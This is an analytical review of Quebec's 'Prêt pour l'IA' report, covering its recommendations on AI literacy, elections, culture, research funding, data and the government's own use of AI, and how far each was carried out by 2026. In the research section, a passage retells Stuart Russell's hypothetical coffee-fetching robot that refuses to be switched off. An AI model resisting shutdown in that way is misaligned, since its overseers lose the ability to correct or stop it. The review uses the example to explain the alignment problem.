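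The Council wanted the government's adult education policy, which was twenty years old and under review, to make AI literacy an explicit aim (RC-14). The main difficulty is that adult learners in Quebec, as in other OECD countries, tend to be young, well educated or employed by large firms. A policy that merely added AI courses would mostly help people who already had the best chances. The directory of courses in RC-15 would make training easier to find, but a factory worker with no degree would also need different courses, because 88% of the 43 AI programmes in a 2021 inventory were at universities, mostly at graduate level.

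RP-5 deals with the shortage of trainers. Specialist institutes such as Mila and IVADO could train staff at college technology-transfer centres, professional orders and business support organisations, who would then train thousands of workers. This is a sensible way to reach small firms, which are more likely to trust an adviser from their own industry. But a 2018 strategy had already urged vigorous action on training, and five years later there were still too few trainers. The Council set no budget and no target for the number of people to train, so the same failure could easily happen again.

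The province's progress on these measures since 2024 is uncertain. A guide for teachers on using chatbots in class would help, but it wouldn't fulfil RP-4, which is about what students have to learn. For RP-5, the evidence would be a funded programme that reports how many trainers it has produced and how many workers they have taught.

### Elections

Critical thinking is also one defence against political fakes. The main example in *Prêt pour l'IA* is an audio recording posted on Facebook during Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a politician and a journalist seemed to discuss how to buy votes from the Roma minority. Both called it a fake, and fact-checkers at Agence France-Presse found signs of AI manipulation. But the recording was hard to rebut because it appeared in the last 48 hours before the vote, when the media and politicians are supposed to stay silent under Slovak rules. Meta's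 policy against such manipulation covered only video.

The case is good evidence that a fake can exploit gaps in older rules. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy go further and call it a telling example of how such material can influence a result, but their account doesn't show that the fake changed any votes.

In October 2023, the chief electoral officer, who heads Élections Québec, asked whether the province should ban bots and AI from spreading political advertising. He also proposed a register of online election ads, which could include their cost and the criteria used to target voters. The Council didn't take a position on the ban, but in RC-7 it encouraged the government to strengthen Élections Québec's ability to study AI's effects on elections, protect democracy from harmful uses and explore how AI might support public debate. The recommendation was reasonable because the agency had limited means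 to detect interference.

One of the more hopeful ideas, suggested in a footnote, is that "digital twins" of candidates could answer voters' questions online. This is doubtful, because the twins would rely on much the same technology as deepfakes and might make it harder to tell when a candidate had really said something. A better idea is that every citizen should be able to vote, get information and challenge the government without using AI or a digital platform. It would be fairly easy to check whether they could, but the Council didn't include this idea in any of its 37 recommendations.

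The natural deadline for RC-7 was the October 2026 general election, the first since the report. It is unclear whether Élections Québec had its expert committee and extra capacity by then. Stricter election law would cover only part of the recommendation, because someone would still have to detect the fakes.

### The environment

The environmental measures are the mildest in these chapters. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy expect AI to help predict floods and forest fires, help farmers use less water and fertiliser, and save energy. In an annex, they mention BrainBox AI, a Quebec company whose systems reduce energy use in clients' buildings by 10% to 30%. They weigh these benefits against the electricity AI consumes and the pollution from mining metals for its hardware. Efficiency gains can also harm the environment. For example, better recommendation algorithms could increase online shopping and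 therefore deliveries.

"Prêt pour l'IA" quotes the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying that AI's emissions are comparable to those of the aviation industry. That estimate was almost certainly too high for 2023, when all the world's data centres, which did much besides AI, emitted far less than aviation. The report also gives a figure for training one AI system without naming it, and such figures depend heavily on the model and its source of power. Quebec's electricity is nearly all hydroelectric, so averages from elsewhere would be a poor guide to the emissions from training a model there.

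This uncertainty is a good reason for the research in RC-10 and the common measures in RC-11. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy write that better measures could eventually lead to compulsory disclosure of the footprint of AI systems and data centres in Quebec. This is the strongest idea, but it appears only in the text, and the Council didn't recommend it. A disclosure rule would be much easier to verify than "support" for research or for organisations (RC-12).

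### Culture

According to the Council, generative AI can replace artists' work, and recommendation algorithms can make that work hard to find. Leaders of the video game industry expected AI to do half the work of developing a game within five to ten years, up from 5%. The Union des artistes, which represents performers, was worried about actors who dub films.

RC-9 is meant to stop developers from putting artists' work, image and voice into generative models without consent. The Council treats all three as matters for federal copyright reform. But Quebec's Civil Code already protects people against some unauthorised uses of their image and voice, so the province could do more for dubbing actors without waiting for the federal government. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy note that the federal government had just launched a consultation on whether to revise copyright law because of AI, but only a consent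 requirement would satisfy RC-9.

Performers from francophone Quebec accounted for only 5.3% of the most-streamed tracks in the province in 2022. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy quote a researcher who blames services such as Spotify for using the same algorithm in Quebec as in the rest of Canada. That may be part of the reason, but the figure measures what people played, not what the services recommended, and listeners may have preferred other music. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also cite, in a footnote, a study of Deezer, a service popular in French-speaking countries, in which only 13% of 260,000 recommendations were for francophone content. This weakens the researcher's explanation, since treating Quebec as a separate market might not be enough to make francophone music more discoverable.

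Federal law was of little help because it didn't let the broadcasting regulator intervene in the platforms' algorithms. The Council therefore encouraged Quebec to use its own powers, including legislation (RC-8). The culture minister, Mathieu Lacombe, tabled Bill 109 in May 2025, and the National Assembly adopted it later that year. The bill created a law on the discoverability of francophone cultural content, which lets the government require platforms to carry a certain amount of that content. The law's title doesn't mention Indigenous content, which RC-8 also covers.

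The law matches much of RC-8 but seems to have a different origin. L'Écho de Laval's *Québec a besoin de sa propre stratégie sur l'IA, conclut un comité* traces it to a report that a government advisory committee published in January 2024, the same month the Council delivered its own. The two reports do share some expertise, as Véronique Guèvremont, a law professor on the committee, had helped produce an earlier report on discoverability that Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy cite.

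By June 2026 the law still had little practical effect, because its main measures depend on regulations and the government hadn't set the quota. L'Écho de Laval also reports that 8.5% of the 10,000 most-played songs in Quebec in 2023 were in French. The 5.3% figure covers francophone performers from Quebec rather than all songs in French, so the higher figure doesn't show an improvement.

The committee published a second report that month, urging the government to move faster and adopt its own AI strategy to protect francophone culture. Guèvremont worried that French-language works are hard to find through chatbots, which more and more people use. A quota designed for a streaming catalogue might not help much when someone asks a chatbot for a film and gets three suggestions. The regulations weren't finished, so the government could still address this before the law took full effect.

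## Research, computing power, data and the government's own use of AI

Chapter 4 of the report covers the people who build AI in Quebec and contains five priority recommendations (RP-6 to RP-10). Chapter 5 covers the government's own use of AI and contains one (RP-11). The two chapters also include ten complementary recommendations. Nearly all of these measures would cost public money, but the Council proposed a budget only for RP-11, a fund for AI projects in public bodies.

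### Research and King Midas

Under RP-6, the government would invest "de manière significative" (significantly) in AI research, especially in the humanities and social sciences. Priority subjects would include AI safety, AI's effects on society and the conditions for adopting it successfully. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy argue that current funding lets researchers tackle only a fraction of the problems, but they don't estimate how much more funding is needed. Their comparison with other countries doesn't help much, because it includes a French plan worth nearly $3.2 billion over five years, part of which pays for spreading AI through the economy.

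They use "safety" broadly. The term covers self-driving cars that must cope with a deer or sudden fog, recruitment software that discriminates by race, and ways to stop people from using AI to commit fraud or make biological weapons. It also includes alignment, the problem of making a system do what people really want.

A box explains alignment through King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He got exactly what he asked for, and turned his daughter to gold when he embraced her. An AI system with a badly worded goal could go wrong in the same way. The box also gives the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee every morning. The robot might refuse to let its owner switch it off because it can't fetch coffee when it is off, even if it is neither malicious nor afraid of dying.

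The box is a good introduction, but the chapter defines alignment in two ways. In the main text, an aligned system does what its designers intend. In the box, it also respects human rights and social values. A chatbot that defrauds people as its designer intended would meet only the first definition. The Midas story covers only part of the problem, because Midas stated the wrong wish, whereas a modern AI system learns from training and can pick up a goal that nobody stated. Solving that takes technical research, but RP-6 doesn't reserve any of the funding increase for it, so a government could spend the whole increase on studies of how shops adopt AI and still claim to have followed the recommendation.

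The case for including the social sciences is good, since engineers can't decide by themselves how to trade fairness against privacy. But researchers tend to stay within their own discipline, partly because funding rules reward projects that do. At the time, no college or undergraduate programme let students become experts in AI development while also learning a field such as law or forestry. RC-16 would support the training of such "bilingual" specialists, and RC-17 would encourage researchers to work with companies and public bodies. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggest that research programmes add criteria that reward collaboration, which would cost little and be easy to check.

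IVADO, one of the research organisations with a stake in this money, supplied two of the 15 co-leads: Luc Vinet and Catherine Régis, its director of social innovation and international policy. In a statement the day after publication, *"Prêt pour l'IA" report* (2024), IVADO called its role in developing the recommendations "significant" and promised to be very active in carrying them out. The consortium also said the report's directions matched its own research programme on responsible AI. It presented all this as good news and didn't discuss a conflict of interest.

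The overlap doesn't make RP-6 wrong. People who know enough about AI research to advise on it usually work in it, and the co-leads from the unions and professional orders had much less to gain from research grants. But an outside estimate of researchers' needs would have made the request more convincing.

### Companies that test AI

Recommendation RP-7 would help companies develop and sell tools that monitor AI systems, make them safer, measure their quality or certify them. For example, the government could widen an existing grant programme to cover projects that involve experts in law, ethics or psychology, even if the result is an audit method rather than software.

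If the framework law led to compulsory audits, someone would have to carry them out, so it makes sense to build up that industry early. But demand depends largely on the law, because a company has little reason to pay for a certificate that no rule or customer requires. Quebec probably still has no general AI law, though foreign buyers who face stricter rules at home could make up part of the missing demand.

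Companies that sell abroad need to know the international standards. Quebecers already help write some of them. Olivier Blais of Moov AI, for instance, was leading work on an AI standard at ISO. But few Quebec companies can afford to send staff to standards meetings, and there was no strategy to coordinate those who went. RC-19 would create one, along with practical tools such as checklists to help organisations apply the resulting standards.

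Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy cite a study in which 70% of Quebec companies said AI met none of their functional needs and 30% knew little about it. They find this worrying, though some of those companies may have been right that AI didn't meet their needs. RC-18 would use existing government programmes to speed up the move to digital tools, and especially to promote good practice in collecting and handling data.

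### Computing power and a "CERN for AI"

Under RP-8, the government would give more support to organisations such as Calcul Québec, which provides computing services to researchers, and QScale, whose data centres can house supercomputers. It would also actively support the creation of an international body for AI research with a branch in Quebec. This body would be modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, where countries share machines that few could afford alone.

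Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy argue that Google, Microsoft and a few other companies have far more computing power than almost any university or government. They want researchers and regulators to have enough to test the big companies' systems thoroughly and find flaws. This is one of the report's more useful ideas for dealing with foundation models, which the proposed law barely covers. A regulator that couldn't run its own tests would have to rely on what developers told it.

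Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy estimate that the international centre would cost billions of dollars, shared among its members. Quebec could offer a cold climate, hydroelectric power and experience of hosting international AI organisations, which are good reasons to put the machines there. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy mention both building ambitious systems for health and education and testing the limits of large language models, but don't say which would come first, though both would compete for the same processors.

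A province can't create an organisation like this by itself, and "actively supporting" it could mean anything from funding a branch to mentioning the idea in a speech.

### A cultural data bank and a data strategy

RP-9 addresses the small amount of French material, especially from Quebec, in the data used to train generative AI. By one estimate, 90% of the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 was in English. A member of the Council's team asked ChatGPT which song by the Quebec band Beau Dommage a famous Quebec singer had covered. It gave made-up examples of well-known covers of "La complainte du phoque en Alaska" by Mario Pelchat and Michel Louvain, and wrongly stated that Félix Leclerc had not recorded the song.

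The Council's proposed database is modelled on the Nordic Pile, which the state-backed organisation AI Sweden built to train language models in Swedish. The Nordic Pile includes literature, newspapers, government websites and online discussions. Quebec's version could add songs, radio programmes, films, photographs and architectural plans. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggest that the national library and archives run it, and that contributors receive adequate compensation. Indigenous communities would work closely on the part in their languages.

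The Beau Dommage test is dated, because current models know much more and can look up facts online. The case for Indigenous languages is stronger, since some have so little text online that developers can't just collect more. A bank that paid contributors would also be fairer to artists than taking their work without consent. But the Council left open who could use the bank and on what terms. If anyone could use it for free, it might mainly benefit the foreign companies whose products it was supposed to improve on.

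RP-10 is broader, calling for a national strategy to get companies, researchers, public bodies and civil society to share data. The strategy would choose worthwhile projects, promote common formats, support secure infrastructure and offer incentives such as tax relief. As an example, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy describe how researchers tracked COVID-19 through municipal wastewater. That was useful but also an easy case, because sewage samples don't identify individual patients and no company loses a competitive advantage by sharing them. A supermarket's purchase records would be much harder to share, and the chapter offers little for such cases beyond a general promise of strict protection without needless obstacles.

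It is unclear how far the government has acted on these five priorities. Progress on research funding and computing power is especially hard to check, because the Council set no target for either and the government was already funding bodies such as Calcul Québec. An ordinary budget renewal could therefore look like compliance. A cultural data bank would be easier to recognise, since it would need a custodian, a catalogue and rules for access. There is no clear sign that Quebec had one by late 2026, or that the "CERN for AI" had moved beyond a proposal.

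### A fund for public projects

The Quebec government spends and invests more than $137 billion a year, about a quarter of the province's GDP, so its choices could shape the market for AI. Yet it had started few AI projects by early 2024, partly because it had set aside no money to launch them. RP-11 would create a programme called "IA pour le Québec" (AI for Quebec) to pay for highly strategic projects in ministries, public agencies, state-owned companies and municipalities. Bodies responsible for essential services such as health care and education would get priority.

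Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy propose a budget of at least $100 million to $120 million a year. They take the US$3.3 billion in AI contracts that the American federal government awarded in 2022 and adjust it for population and the exchange rate. Quebec has roughly 2.6% as many people as the United States, which gives about US$87 million, or nearly C$120 million. This is a weak way to set a budget, even though the arithmetic is correct, because the two governments have different responsibilities. The American government buys AI for its military, while Quebec's runs hospitals and schools. The calculation also leaves out what Quebec's projects would cost.

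Some cities were already using AI in modest ways. Saint-Jean-sur-Richelieu used it to spot potholes and cracks on its 650 kilometres of road, and Trois-Rivières used it to predict water quality at a beach so the city knew when to close it. The Council also suggested a "reverse showcase", in which public bodies would describe a problem and invite researchers and start-ups to solve it.

The Quebec government first responded to RP-11 with a centre of experts in AI, analytics and automation, housed in the digital ministry. It presented the centre on 29 February 2024 as a response to the recommendations on strategic projects and staff skills. The centre's teams could help a hospital plan a project, but that help would not pay for carrying it out. It is uncertain whether the government also created the fund.

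### The register of government AI

In the same announcement, the Gouvernement du Québec cited RC-21, which called for a public register of AI systems in public bodies. The government required these bodies to declare every information asset, project or other initiative involving AI, and to carry out any recommendation or framework on AI that the ministry might issue. The announcement didn't mention a duty to publish the declarations, so at that point the government had an internal inventory rather than the register the Council wanted.

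The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Public portrait of the uses of AI in the Quebec public administration* (2024) is an open data file drawn from the declarations. Its metadata gives 8 November 2024 as the publication date. The file covers projects in development and in production, and its licence lets anyone reuse the data.

Quebec therefore has what amounts to a public register, which journalists and researchers can use to see what public bodies have declared. L'Écho de Laval's *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire* (2026) reports that 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 projects by June 2026.

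One limit of the register is that it depends on public bodies recognising and reporting their own AI. The Council also wanted each entry to explain a system's purpose, actions and effects, and it is less clear that the file covers the effects. La Financière agricole du Québec, a public agency that serves farmers, has what appears to be a declaration form on its website. The form includes a question about whether a project will use personal or sensitive data. The answer is useful, but it doesn't show what happens to someone when the system makes a mistake.

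### Rules for public bodies

For riskier systems, the Council wanted Quebec to copy and extend two federal tools (RC-22). The first, a directive on automated decisions, lets an AI system make a final decision alone only when the impact is low, and requires departments to tell people that AI is involved. The second is a questionnaire with more than 50 questions about a system's risks and more than 30 about reducing them. The federal directive covers administrative decisions, such as granting a permit, but not chatbots. The Council wanted Quebec's version to cover every AI system in the public service.

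Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy add that independent outsiders should assess high-impact systems before and after launch, and that suppliers shouldn't be able to block these assessments by citing trade secrets. This may be the best safeguard in the chapter, because a public body that has already paid for a system has a reason to overlook its faults.

The government began with a softer measure, an order the digital minister signed in June 2024. The *Arrêté numéro 2024-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2024) sets out ten principles for public bodies, including fairness, security, transparency, human responsibility and sustainability. Public bodies must apply them throughout a system's life and make sure their suppliers do too, and the government can verify compliance.

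Explainability is the most useful principle for citizens. It calls for a clear explanation of any decision that concerns them, and the order suggests describing how different inputs would have led to the result they wanted. The Council's proposed right to know wouldn't provide such an explanation. However, the order gives only examples of how a body "peut justifier" (can justify) that it has followed each principle, which leaves the body a lot of room to decide what is enough.

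The next step was a plan. In the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Mesures clés 2024-2026* (2025), the ministry said its measures reflected the Council's recommendations, among other sources. Several match closely:

| No. | What the Council encourages | What the ministry planned |
|---|---|---|
| RC-20 | Strengthen the government's own AI rules and apply them faster | A directive on roles and responsibilities, and guidance on generative AI |
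| RC-22 | Quebec versions of the federal directive and questionnaire, covering all AI systems | Rules on automated decisions, and a tool for assessing risks and impacts |
| RC-23 | A plan to involve citizens and civil servants in designing and evaluating AI | A consultation of citizens, at a later date |
| RC-24 | Strict responsibility criteria for public tenders and research funding | Tools for assessing the environmental impact of AI projects |
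| RC-25 | Faster work on recruiting, training and supporting staff | A training strategy, and studies of the jobs AI could change |

The ministry also planned to require public bodies to disclose when they use AI in a service or to generate images, video or audio. The Council wanted the framework law to include a right to know, and this requirement would give people something close to it when they deal with the government.

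These were plans, and some were weaker than the recommendations. The ministry had intended to consult citizens about AI in government, the kind of public involvement that RC-23 was supposed to increase, but it postponed this because the Council was already running its own consultation. On staffing, the Council noted that recent AI graduates with a master's or doctorate could start at $150,000 or more in the private sector, and it suggested bonuses and new job categories. The ministry's measures address training but not pay.

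The report was followed by at least one binding rule, an instruction from the Gouvernement du Québec that requires every public body to set up a governance structure for generative AI that suits its needs. A guide from the Gouvernement du Québec (2025) applies the ten principles to generative AI projects and to the outside partners who help design or use them. The instruction and the guide fill a gap, since the government's 2021 AI strategy predated ChatGPT. But RC-22 covers more than generative AI, and an older kind of system that scores benefit claims could do more harm than a chatbot that drafts emails. It is unclear whether the government has adopted the broader directive on automated decisions.

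### Buying AI and putting it to work

Public tenders are one of the government's strongest means of influencing suppliers, because a supplier that ignores the conditions can lose the contract. Quebec's public bodies awarded more than $16 billion in contracts in 2019–2020, but had no clear guidance on what made an AI purchase responsible. Under RC-24, the government would write environmental, economic, ethical, legal and social criteria into its tenders and research programmes.

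The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique planned to add more AI products to a catalogue from which public bodies can buy without a tender. This would save time, but criteria that apply only to tenders would not cover those purchases. The simplest solution would be to apply the same criteria to products before they enter the catalogue.

More than two years after the report, the work on tenders was still at an early stage. Larouche and Lunardi (2026) listed the legal questions AI raises in public procurement in *Inventaire des questions juridiques liées à l'intelligence artificielle dans les marchés publics*, written for IVADO and the province's Treasury Board secretariat. The questions cover bidders who use AI to write their offers, officials who use it to evaluate them, and software that might help companies collude. At the secretariat's request, Larouche and Lunardi concentrated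 on AI in the tendering process and AI that comes as part of another product, and gave less attention to contracts for AI itself. They did not settle the questions, and practical advice for buyers is due in a second document.

In November 2026, IVADO (2026), CEIMIA and Future Earth Canada proposed 48 good practices for buying AI responsibly. The criteria in RC-24 could be based on these practices, but public bodies won't have to follow them unless the government adopts them.

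Public bodies have been fairly cautious about offering AI tools directly to citizens. In 2024 the government tested a generative AI chatbot for its main website, Québec.ca, and found that it made too many mistakes. Jonathan Kelly, an assistant deputy minister, told L'Écho de Laval's news agency that the government had chosen to deploy such tools internally first. A call-centre employee, for example, can use one to find an answer faster and check it before passing it on. Barile (2026), in *Quebec government taking action on AI initiatives, says senior official*, reports that the public will have to wait to use the chatbots directly. This caution is roughly what a responsible user of AI should show, since the trial exposed the errors before they could mislead anyone looking for a public service.

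In the last year of the 2021–2026 strategy, the new government decided to dismantle the digital ministry, so another part of government will have to take over the register and any unfinished rules.
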